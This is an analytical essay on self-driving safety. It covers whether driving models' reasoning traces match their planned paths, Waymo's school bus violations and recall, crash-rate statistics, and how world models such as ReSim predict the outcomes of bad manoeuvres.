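Across the models and benchmarks the researchers tried, changing the meaning of the reasoning trace moved the planned path much less than blanking out the cameras did. In a separate test, they erased the objects that the models had cited as reasons (157 for Alpamayo 1.5) and let each model write a new trace and plan a new path. They conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving.

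A weak response to false text isn't necessarily a fault. If the trace wrongly describes the road as clear and the camera detects a pedestrian, the car should brake. A policy that followed the text would be more faithful to it but also more dangerous. Another problem with the strict definition is that a decision such as "yield, keep lane" isn't detailed enough to determine a path, so the decoder has to use the scene to work out where the lane runs and how far away the pedestrian is. A realistic aim would be for the text to determine the choice of manoeuvre and the images to determine its details, with a safeguard for when the two conflict.

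### Pinocchio

Foutter and colleagues propose to reward consistency at every step of the reasoning rather than only between the text and the path. Their own planner, a different model from Alpamayo, describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it and then gives a trajectory. Pinocchio, a vision-language model trained as a critic, makes five checks:

1. Does the scene description fit the camera image?
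2. Does the justification follow from the scene description?
3. Does the named manoeuvre follow from the justification?
4. Does the trajectory carry out the named manoeuvre?
5. Does the trajectory also do what the justification describes?

In the fallen-tree scene, the first check would fail if the text placed the tree in the wrong lane, and the fourth would fail if the text described a lane change but the path went straight.

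For each check, Pinocchio estimates the probability that the two parts are consistent, and the planner's reward includes the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is about −0.5. If one drops to 0.01, the sum falls to about −5.0, so high scores on four checks cannot make up for one clear contradiction. Another part of the reward still favours paths close to the human driver's.

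Pinocchio was trained on 40,000 examples, some with deliberate contradictions, labelled by Google's Gemini model. On a sample of 100, Gemini's labels matched the majority label of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. The second check is the least reliable because the paper defines it as comparing the justification with the scene description, but Gemini was instructed to compare it with the camera image.

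The researchers trained the planner on American drives and tested it on about 20,000 German scenes. All five checks held in 61.4% of the scenes, compared with 57.5% for a planner rewarded for matching reference explanations and 43.4% for one rewarded only for an accurate path. The paper's summary gives these gains as "4%" and "18%", but they are percentage points. On American scenes, the planner's gain over the one rewarded for matching explanations was only 2.4 points. Its paths were about 4% less accurate than those of the planner rewarded only for accuracy.

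The four-point gain is weak evidence that Pinocchio improves on Alpamayo's training. The planner it beat was trained with a reward modelled on Alpamayo's reasoning grade, but without the rule that checks text against trajectory, which NVIDIA found essential for consistency. Gemini labelled Pinocchio's training data and also judged the results, so any systematic error it makes could affect both. Even with Pinocchio, nearly four in ten plans failed at least one check.

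Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare situations. They took 66 German scenes and used Gemini to paint a hazard into each, such as a fire in the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then compared each model's output before and after the change. A response counted only if it earned full marks:

| Model | Text responded correctly | Path responded correctly | Text and path responded consistently |
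|---|---|---|---|
| Planner trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Planner trained on reference explanations | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Planner trained on path accuracy | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The 1.6-times improvement over Alpamayo in the last column is a difference of five scenes to three, which could easily be chance. All four models did badly, but the test may be unfair because none had trained on AI-generated images. Foutter and colleagues describe editing a forward-facing camera frame, but Alpamayo uses several frames from several cameras, so it may have received conflicting views. They treat the results as indicating the direction of the effect rather than measuring driving ability.

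In a scene with an added cyclist, Alpamayo's text described yielding, but the path it produced steered without slowing down. The planner trained on path accuracy generated text about needing to slow down, but then sped up. A supervisor who read only the text would have thought both models were dealing with the cyclist.

### What a trace can contribute to oversight

Nobody can read ten traces a second, so oversight during a journey would have to be automatic. Software could compare each trace with its trajectory and switch to a cautious fallback when the trace describes yielding but the trajectory accelerates. This would have caught both errors in the cyclist scene. It works even if the trace had no influence on the trajectory, because a contradiction is still a warning sign. However, if a consistency score of 0.85 means that about 15% of plans fail the rule, a car that plans ten times a second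 would raise more than one alarm a second, many of them false alarms caused by the software failing to interpret the trace. The monitor would also miss the most dangerous case, in which neither the trace nor the trajectory reflects a hazard.

A reasoning trace is a useful lead after a crash. After the Santa Monica collision, NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the decisions its car had made beforehand. If a car with a model like Alpamayo had produced the trace "slowing for children near the school" but kept its speed, investigators would have reason to examine how it plans rather than how it detects children. But a trace that didn't mention the children wouldn't prove that the network had missed them, since the decoder can use image information that never reaches the text. To find out what affected the driving, investigators would need to rerun the scene with the children removed and with the text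 altered. A safety case that relied on traces would need the same kind of evidence.

The evidence would also have to come from the model that was driving. If a manufacturer uses Alpamayo to train a smaller network, as NVIDIA intends, the large model's traces can help engineers label and sort the training data. But those traces don't explain why the smaller network braked or failed to brake, even if it was trained to copy the large model's paths.

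## Waymo and stopped school buses: violations reported after a recall

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a stop sign that swings from the side of the bus) out, and wait until the signals end. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past such buses. Waymo changed the software and filed a recall, but the violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked.

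### From the first report to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away along its left side, passing close to students who were getting off and then the extended stop arm. On 17 October, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2,000 cars. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

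Most of the later evidence came from Austin, Texas, where school buses carry cameras that record illegal passing. On 5 November, Waymo assured the Austin school district that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), counting 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's assurance. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law.

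Four days later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. Phil Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo refused the district's request. Koopman has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years and is one of the company's more persistent critics.

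Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 cars, but none had to go to a workshop, because Waymo owns them all and had already sent them the new software between 5 and 17 November. The gradual release weakens the evidence in the district's letter, because some of the five later violations may have involved cars still running the old software. A violation on 1 December is harder to explain this way, since it happened after the release had ended. A complaint quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas* describes a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a full minute before the Waymo passed.

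### Why the cars drove on

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as obstructing that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way. The features already existed, but the problem appeared with a software release of 20 August that changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September.

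In these cases the car had detected the bus and begun to obey the rule. A mistaken prediction then brought the rule into conflict with the reasonable aim of making room for a bus that is trying to pull out, and the system wrongly put that aim first. After Waymo's fix, avoiding obstruction no longer takes precedence over staying stopped for a bus with active signals.

Public documents do not show whether a learned component was at fault. Waymo uses neural networks to predict other road users' movements, but its description of the change would fit a retrained network, a new threshold or a revised hand-written rule. Waymo left the recall form's field for the cause blank. Koopman notes that end-to-end learning would be expected to do badly in rare situations with special rules, such as a stop sign on a bus, which means something different from one on a post. He doesn't claim that this caused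 the violations.

Waymo's explanation may also cover only some of the violations. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all issued for violations between 25 September and 14 November, whereas the district had counted 19 violations by 20 November. The police may not issue a citation for every violation, so this difference is weak evidence. But an Austin official told School Transportation News (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*) that the cars treat a bus like a stop sign, and that some pass without stopping. A car that never stops has probably failed for a different reason from one that stops and then tries to make room.

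### Violations after the recall

On 23 January 2026, the NTSB opened its own investigation, which focuses on Austin. Education Week (2026) reports 23 incidents in Austin and nine in Atlanta by then. The NTSB's preliminary report of 3 March describes one violation on 12 January and mentions another on 14 January. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports one more on 25 March. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

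NHTSA opened its investigation of the recall, known as a recall query, on 6 November 2026. It covers 2,895 cars and replaces the October 2025 investigation. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's filing, in which NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and states that "a majority" happened after 17 November 2025, when the whole fleet had the new software. The public version of the filing does not give the total. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, try to identify what caused the later incidents. The agency has not found that the fix failed. Waymo replied in a statement carried by The Straits Times that its cars had improved significantly around school buses and had received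 no citations since March 2026.

NHTSA's statement that a majority of the incidents occurred after the fix is compatible with a real improvement, because the two periods differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the period afterwards includes roughly 30 school weeks. Suppose NHTSA found 40 incidents in the first period and 60 in the second. Most would have occurred after the fix, but the weekly number would have fallen from about 4.4 to 2. The statement does show that the update did not end the violations.

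Waymo's figure of no citations since March is consistent with good behaviour, but also with violations that nobody recorded. A citation depends on somebody recording the car and on the police acting, and Koopman points out that most reports come from Austin because its buses have cameras. The period also includes the summer holidays.

The two sides also disagree about how the cars compare with people. When Waymo announced the recall, it said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman roughly estimates that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. The Austin official put illegal passes by all drivers at a little over 7,000. Waymo accounts for a very small share of these, but also for a small share of the city's traffic. A fair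 comparison requires the number of stopped buses that each group encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo for its number in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent a week before the company filed the recall. Neither claim can be checked until that number is public.

### The question to a worker in Michigan

The violation on 12 January involved a person as well as software. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) bases its account on video. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, an empty Waymo was driving east on East Oltorf Street in Austin. A school bus facing the other way had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.

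The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind it did the same. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus hit anyone.

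The car was already acting correctly when it requested human help, and it would have obeyed the law if it had waited for the bus to leave. The human's answer led it to commit a violation, although the car had requested help because it was uncertain about a bus in good light.

Whether remote help makes a car safer depends on how the system combines the car's judgement with the remote worker's. Suppose that each mistakes active signals for inactive ones once in 100 cases, and that their errors are independent. If the car moves only when both judge the signals to be off, it wrongly passes one bus in 10,000. If the worker's answer decides the matter, the car wrongly passes one in 100 of the buses it refers to the worker, the same rate as if the car had decided alone.

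In practice the worker may do worse than these figures suggest. A car requests help with scenes that are hard for its software to interpret, and if the worker sees them through the car's cameras, anything that obscures the lights from the car may also obscure them from the worker. The NTSB has not yet reported what the worker saw or how long the answer took. It is also unknown whether the car still used its own estimate after receiving the answer. Six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo what criteria the car and the remote staff use to decide whether a car may proceed past a stopped bus. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised wider concerns about how companies use such workers.

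Wrongly driving on is also a much worse mistake than wrongly waiting, because it can kill a child rather than just delay the traffic behind the car. A safer design would let one person's answer keep the car stopped but require stronger evidence before it moves, such as a second person's agreement or the car's own detection that the stop arms have folded in.

Four of the five other vehicles passed the bus while Waymo's car was waiting, which counts in Waymo's favour. All five would also be bad examples for a network trained to imitate human drivers, but the NTSB does not suggest that the surrounding traffic influenced the car or the worker in this case.

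### Why a fix may not generalise

The recall corrected how the software ranks two aims after the car has recognised a bus and its signals. On 12 January the software was uncertain about the signals themselves, so even a perfect correction would not have helped. NHTSA's plan to determine the causes of the violations after the recall matters because some may be repeats of the old fault, while others may have causes that the update did not address.

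The situations also vary more than the simple rule suggests. In Atlanta the car came from the right of the bus and the stop arm was on the left, so the bus probably hid it at first. In Austin the car was facing the bus across several lanes. The NTSB notes that the road was undivided, which matters because many states do not require oncoming traffic to stop on a divided road. The district's morning hours begin at 5:20, when it is dark for much of the year. Later, low sun can wash out the red lamps. Because the lamps flash, a single camera image may show one while it is off. A lorry in the next lane can hide the stop arm completely.

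Four directions of approach, three kinds of light and three degrees of obstruction give 36 combinations. NHTSA's request also distinguishes between a bus that is preparing to load, loading or finishing, which raises the total to 108. Differences in road layout, weather and make of bus would raise it further. A few dozen recorded violations cannot cover all of these combinations. If engineers train a network on those recordings, or adjust a rule until it handles them, they learn that the system now handles the known cases and perhaps similar ones.

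Besides using its recordings, Waymo brought two cars to a parking lot in Austin, where the district provided seven school buses from different manufacturers, according to a document published by the Oregon Legislature. This is a good way to check whether the cars recognise different buses, but it is less suited to testing the fault behind the recall, which arose when the system classified the car as being in a priority vehicle's way. Reproducing that fault would require traffic and a bus that appeared about to move.

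A repair can also create new faults. The August release was meant to change predictions, but it changed how the cars behaved at school buses through features that had not caused this problem before. Engineers therefore have to repeat the bus tests for every release, even those unrelated to buses.

### Flooded roads and red lights

In another Waymo recall, covering 3,791 cars, the system again detected a danger and then responded wrongly, as it had at the school buses. On 20 April 2026, an empty car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its service in the city for weeks.

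This time, however, Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain. On the day of the incident, it restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive, and it filed the recall while still developing the permanent software remedy, as NHTSA (2026) confirmed in its acknowledgement. In Austin, it had updated the software and kept driving during school hours.

In June 2026 Waymo recalled its software again because cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the car might fail to recognise the zone or wrongly prioritise avoiding other hazards. Here too Waymo restricted freeway driving before it had a remedy. The remedy combines changed priorities with greater use of remote assistance (NHTSA, 2026), so its success will partly depend on the kind of human judgement that failed on 12 January.

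NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns a system that a driver is supposed to supervise. The agency opened it on 7 October 2025, and it covers 2,882,566 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). The agency had 58 reports of violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and collided with another vehicle. According to NHTSA's text, reprinted in Center for Auto Safety's *2026 Tesla Model 3*, some of these cars had first come to a complete stop, much like the Waymos in Austin.

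Several of the Tesla incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. A fix at one junction is weak evidence that the system will behave correctly at others, unless Tesla also found and removed the underlying cause. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (NHTSA, 2025) states that the agency will assess whether the system detects traffic signals accurately and responds to them appropriately. The agency was still collecting answers in March 2026, when it gave Tesla until 17 April to complete one of them (NHTSA, 2026). That month, NHTSA also upgraded a separate Tesla investigation, which concerns poor visibility (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*).

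### Waymo's crash record

Despite these failures, Waymo's crash record looks much better than that of human drivers. When Waymo announced the school bus recall, it claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, a reduction of about 92%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). A year later the company claimed 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises Safety Concerns*. Head Topics, a news aggregator, gets details of the 12 January exchange wrong, so its figure needs to be confirmed with Waymo's own data.

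The most detailed peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), is older and covers driverless trips up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's cars with human drivers of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same areas, which is fairer than a comparison with the whole country. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer crashes with other vehicles at junctions that led to a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types examined.

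The researchers work for Waymo. Their crash counts come from reports that companies must submit to NHTSA, which outsiders can check, but the mileage comes from Waymo. A more basic limitation is that the data end seven months before the software release that caused the school bus fault. Koopman argues that if the violations were new in autumn 2025, Waymo's earlier miles were driven by different software and did not predict how the newer software would behave around buses. He asks why, if the violations were not new, Waymo had neither noticed nor corrected them.

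### How many miles would be enough

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's mileage is barely enough to measure them. Suppose that a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death and that human drivers cause *r* deaths per mile. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous as the human drivers, the probability of seeing no deaths would be:

probability of no deaths = e^(−r × n)

To claim with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse, this probability has to fall to 5%. That happens when r × n is about 3:

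miles needed = 3 ÷ r

The United States has recently had about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million vehicle miles, so the fleet would need 3 ÷ 0.000000012, or 250 million miles. Waymo's total of more than 200 million is close to that. But the formula requires that nobody has died, and the national rate counts every death on the road, whoever was to blame. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco struck a line of stationary vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in one of the others was killed. Each death that counts raises the distance needed:

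| Deaths in the fleet's crashes | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | about 395 million |
| 2 | about 525 million |

The right human rate for comparison is also uncertain, because Waymo's cars drive mainly in cities and the national figure includes fast rural roads. If the comparable human rate were half the national figure, every distance in the table would double.

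The software also keeps changing, as Koopman points out, which makes the problem harder. The fleet drove about 16 million miles in the roughly eight weeks that the faulty release was in wide use. At the human rate, that distance would result in about 0.2 deaths on average. A release five times as deadly as human drivers would still have had a 38% chance of causing none. Counting deaths therefore can't establish that a single release is safe, so developers have to rely on tests before release and on more frequent events, such as injuries and near misses.

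### How both records can be true

Waymo's cars can have a low crash rate and still repeatedly pass stopped school buses illegally, because crash rates average over all driving and stopped school buses are a tiny part of it. Suppose that over some distance human drivers would have 100 injury crashes, while Waymo's cars have 20 and illegally pass 50 stopped buses. If one such pass in 1,000 injures a child, Waymo's total rises from 20 to 20.05. If one in ten does, the total rises to 25, which is still far below 100, although nobody would accept injuries to children at that rate.

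The lack of collisions at buses is not much more informative. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault behind the recall, and the Austin district had counted 20 violations by early December, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school buses*. Twenty passes without a collision would be unsurprising even if each carried a collision risk of several per cent. At 95% confidence, 20 such passes rule out only a risk above about 14% per pass.

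Koopman argues that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, and he suggests a points system that would force a fleet to stop. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo because its fleet had far more opportunities to commit violations than one driver does. If a typical person drives 13,000 miles a year, the fleet covered as much in a week as about 150 people do in a year. Unlike 150 separate drivers, though, 3,000 cars can acquire the same fault at once through a software release, which is a reason to respond faster than the authorities would to any one driver.

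A reader who replied to Koopman's article asked whether it would be worth accepting cars that do worse in a few rare situations if they prevent many deaths overall. It might well be, if those were the only two options. But Waymo could also have kept its cars away from stopped buses until the fix was shown to work. The district had asked for this in November 2025, and five months later Waymo did the equivalent for flooded roads within a day. Waymo product manager Vishay Nihalani also set a stricter standard than the reader's when he told Good Morning America that "just operating safely isn't enough" and that the cars also have to follow the rules.

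## ReSim: predicting the consequences of manoeuvres that good drivers avoid

Companies cannot send cars past stopped school buses to measure how often this injures a child, but a world model lets developers compare such manoeuvres without driving them. This only helps if the model's predictions are right for bad manoeuvres as well as good ones, and recordings of good drivers contain very few bad ones. ReSim, a model developed by researchers in Hong Kong and at several partner institutions, is meant to fill this gap with deliberately bad driving in a simulator.

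### What a world model estimates

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, write the task as a conditional probability:

p( Y | H, a )

H is the history of recent camera images and the car's own motion. The proposed action, *a*, is usually a list of future positions. Y is what the sensors would record next. The formula describes a range of futures because the history rarely determines what other people will do. If a pedestrian is standing at the kerb and the car keeps its speed, the model might give a 90% probability that the pedestrian waits and a 10% probability that they step out.

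During training, the model receives a recorded history and the driver's actual path, and learns to reproduce what the camera recorded next. Zhang and colleagues point out that this teaches the effect of an action only if the driver's choice carries no extra information about the world. The choice often does carry extra information. For example, drivers tend to keep going when they can tell that a pedestrian has seen them, which a small image may not show. A model can then learn to predict that pedestrians will wait whenever the plan is to keep going. This resembles the brake light on the dashboard, except that the false cue here distorts a prediction instead of an action.

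To find out what would have happened if a car had braked earlier before a crash, investigators also need the rest of the recording, which shows what the other road users actually did. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 186 cases in the CARLA simulator, where they could change the car's action and replay the same events, such as another car emerging from a side street just after the prediction starts. On a scale where 0 matches a replay without the event and 1 matches a replay with it, the world models Vista and DrivingWorld scored 0.38 and 0.31. When the researchers carried the visible evidence over from the recording, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. Missing a car that nothing in the history reveals is not a fault in a planner, but an investigator who relied on a prediction that left the car out could reach the wrong conclusion about the crash.

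### Video, occupied space and compact states

Some world models, including Vista and ReSim, predict video. They can learn from ordinary dashcam footage, and people can watch their predictions. But video is slow to generate, and a planner needs additional software to detect collisions in it.

Others predict which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied. OccWorld, for example, divides the scene into small three-dimensional cells and forecasts their contents along with the car's movement. Software can then check directly whether the planned path runs through an occupied cell. A map of occupied cells does not by itself include the colour of a traffic light or the flashing lamps on a school bus.

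A world model can also predict a compact internal state instead of images. *Crisp-Drive* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compresses the views from several cameras into a set of numbers, then predicts the reward and how those numbers will change. This makes it practical to run a great many predictions, but engineers can't easily tell whether the numbers still represent a cyclist who was visible in the images.

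### Using predictions to plan and to train

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from in front of a parked van. One car is following closely behind and another is alongside in the next lane. For each possible manoeuvre, the planner draws 1,000 futures from the world model and counts the collisions. All the numbers in this example are invented. Hitting the pedestrian costs 1,000 points, hitting another car costs 100, and delay costs up to 3:

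| Manoeuvre | Hits pedestrian | Hits another car | Delay cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2% | 5% | 3 | 20 + 5 + 3 = 28 |
| Swerve | 1% | 25% | 1 | 10 + 25 + 1 = 36 |
| Continue | 20% | 0% | 0 | 200 |

The planner brakes. But if the world model estimated the risk of continuing at 2% instead of 20%, and its other predictions were right, the planner would calculate a penalty of only 20 points for continuing and would choose to continue.

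The number of sampled futures also matters. Four out of five futures in which the car continues contain no collision, so a planner that sampled only one would usually miss the risk of continuing.

Developers can also run reinforcement learning inside the predictions. Starting from a recorded moment, the policy picks an action, the world model predicts the next state and reward, and the policy picks again from that predicted state. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-SAFE*, add a limit on harm:

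maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ *d*

Here the cost measures safety violations and *d* is the most the designers will accept. The policy can crash thousands of times in training without hurting anyone. The finished car doesn't need to run the world model, so a slow model is less of a problem than it is for planning. However, Qu and colleagues warn that inaccurate predictions can teach the policy unsafe actions, especially early in training, when the world model is still poor.

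### Safe endings to real crashes

Driving logs contain dangerous moments, but someone, often the driver of the recording car, nearly always prevented a crash. A model trained on these logs therefore learns what follows danger almost entirely from cases that ended without a crash, a problem that *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) calls survivorship bias.

The researchers, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested this on 100 recordings of real crashes. They gave Vista and another world model, GEM, the image from half a second before the impact and the path the car actually took. Vista's video showed a collision in 9 of the 100 scenes and GEM's in 12. The videos most often missed the crash because the generated car left the path it was given, for example by stopping in time. In others, the vehicle ahead matched the car's speed, so the gap never closed. In one of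 Vista's videos, a van crossing the road disappeared.

The researchers then trained their own model on about 6,200 crash clips as well as ordinary driving, giving extra weight to the parts of the image that contained other road users. The model showed the collision in 86 of the 100 scenes. The comparison somewhat favours this model because its training clips came from the same collection as the test scenes, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

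A model that has learned to predict crashes may also predict them where none occur. ReSim wrongly showed a collision in 8% of 50 uneventful clips from the crash collection, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. If a planner checked one prediction a second, an 8% false alarm rate could make it brake unnecessarily about every 12 seconds. No model exceeded 1% on ordinary recordings from nuScenes, but even a 1% rate could mean a false alarm about every 100 seconds.

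### How ReSim learns from bad driving

*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) retrains a general text-to-video generator on three kinds of driving data. About four million clips come from online videos filmed around the world, which show many kinds of streets but don't record the car's exact path. Another 85,000 come from NAVSIM and include that path. The remaining 88,000 come from CARLA.

In about half of the CARLA clips, a competent automated driver controls the car for one second, then a script takes over for four. The script may turn the wheel at random, force a lane change, or disable the brakes and accelerate into the vehicle ahead. Deliberately bad driving makes up only about 1% of all the clips. Yang and colleagues rely on the model to learn what real streets look like from the real videos, learn the consequences of bad steering from the simulator, and combine the two.

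ReSim takes nine past images and eight planned positions, and generates four seconds of video. The researchers hid the planned positions in half of the NAVSIM examples, so the model also learned to predict what a human driver would probably do next. They never hid the positions in the CARLA examples. Otherwise, the model might have learned that cars sometimes swerve off the road for no reason, rather than because the planned positions lead off it.

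They also changed the training loss:

total loss = image loss + 0.1 × motion loss

The motion loss compares how the predicted video changes over time with how the real video changes. This should discourage videos in which every image looks plausible but the gap to the car ahead never closes.

Yang and colleagues trained a second network, Video2Reward, to score ReSim's videos. It learned from 35,000 CARLA clips to predict the simulator's own penalty score, which falls when the car collides, runs a red light, leaves the road or drives unreasonably slowly. Video2Reward also scores the videos ReSim generates of plans for real streets. It was never trained on real footage, but it builds on an image network that had already learned general visual features.

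### What the gains of 2% and 25% measure

The simulator data from CARLA made ReSim better at following instructions. In tests on Waymo recordings outside its training data, the requested paths were ones human drivers had taken. The generated car's path differed from the requested one by 0.86 on average, compared with 1.18 for a version trained without CARLA and 1.89 for Vista. For bad paths, 15 people compared videos, and ReSim received the most votes both for realism and for following the path. They judged how the videos looked, so their votes don't show that the predicted outcomes were correct.

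The reported 2% gain in planning mainly shows that ReSim can predict what good human drivers do, and has little to do with predicting bad manoeuvres. ReSim predicted the most natural future video without being given a proposed path, and another network inferred the car's path from that video. The resulting plans had a PDM score of 86.6 on NAVSIM, against 84.6 for LAW, the best earlier planner based on a world model in the comparison. A similar network that received only the past images scored 78.4, so the predicted video helped. DriveDPO scored higher than ReSim without generating any video, though it also used lidar.

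Policy selection is a better test of the main idea. Yang and colleagues took two driving policies, Transfuser and LTF, and picked 300 difficult scenes in which one succeeded and the other failed. ReSim generated a video for each plan, and the car followed the plan with the higher reward:

| How the plan was chosen | PDM score |
|---|---|
| Always LTF | 47.2 |
| Always Transfuser | 47.7 |
| Vista and its own reward | 59.2 |
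| Average of the two plans | 66.8 |
| ReSim trained without CARLA | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 74.1 |
| Perfect choice | 94.2 |

The 25% gain is from 59.2 to 74.1. Vista is a weak baseline here, since averaging the two plans did better. ReSim's gain over that average is 11%.

The scores can also be used to estimate how often ReSim chose correctly. The two policies' scores add up to 94.9 and the better plans average 94.2, so the worse plans average less than 1. To reach 74.1, ReSim must have picked the better plan in roughly 79% of the scenes, compared with about 63% for Vista and 50% for chance. The CARLA data accounts for about 14 of the 300 scenes, a modest contribution for which Yang and colleagues give no margin of error. In ordinary scenes, where both policies usually succeed, choosing between them would bring a much smaller gain.

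The Wisconsin researchers ran a similar test with two newer policies and 200 scenes. Choosing with their model gave a PDM score of 78.3, while choosing with Vista gave 63.7. They did not test ReSim, and the scenes and policies differ between the two studies, so the results don't show whether their model is better than ReSim.

They also recorded a van approaching a pedestrian dummy in six trials and asked each model to choose between braking and continuing. Once the dummy had begun to cross, their model chose braking in all 30 recorded moments, and Vista in 9. Before the crossing, their model chose braking unnecessarily in 3 of 30. A human drove the van at low speed throughout, so the models' choices never affected what happened next.

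Neither model is fast enough for planning in a car. ReSim takes two minutes to generate four seconds of video on a high-end graphics card, and the Wisconsin model takes 23 seconds to generate a clip of 25 images. Generating 1,000 futures for each manoeuvre, as in the pedestrian example, would take ReSim more than four days.

### Why the best-scoring plan is overrated

Choosing the plan with the highest predicted score creates a problem of its own. Each score contains an error:

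predicted score = true score + error

Suppose that 20 plans are equally good, and that the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed around zero. Each score is unbiased, but the winning plan is the one with the highest error, which is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above zero. If every plan's true score is 70 points and the standard deviation is 5, the winner scores about 79 on average. The effect grows with the number of plans, from 0.6 standard deviations with two plans to 2.5 with a hundred.

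If all the plans are equally good, the planner only overestimates the one it chooses. The greater danger is that errors tend to be larger for unusual manoeuvres. Suppose ten careful plans each have a true score of 70, and the errors in their estimated scores have a standard deviation of 2. Ten reckless plans each have a true score of 60, but their errors have a standard deviation of 10 because the world model was trained on few examples of them. On average, the highest estimate will be about 73 among the careful plans and about 75 among the reckless ones, so the planner will choose a reckless plan more often than not. Survivorship bias makes this worse by skewing the errors for reckless plans towards safe outcomes.

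Training a policy inside a world model has the same weakness, because the policy learns whichever actions score well in the model's predictions. Qu and colleagues describe a related problem, that methods trained on fixed recordings tend to overestimate the value of actions that are rare in the data.

### Remedies

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

adjusted score = predicted score − *k* × estimated standard deviation

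With *k* = 1, the best careful plan in the example drops to about 71 and the best reckless one to about 65, so the planner chooses correctly. Uncertainty is hard to estimate, but a common approach is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. Averaging the scores of five models with independent errors also reduces the standard deviation of the error by a factor of about 2.2.

But models trained on similar logs are likely to make the same mistakes. In the crash test, Vista found 9 collisions and GEM found 12, so at least 79 of the 100 were missed by both models. A planner that treated their agreement as a sign of certainty would have assigned high confidence to wrong predictions in most of the scenes.

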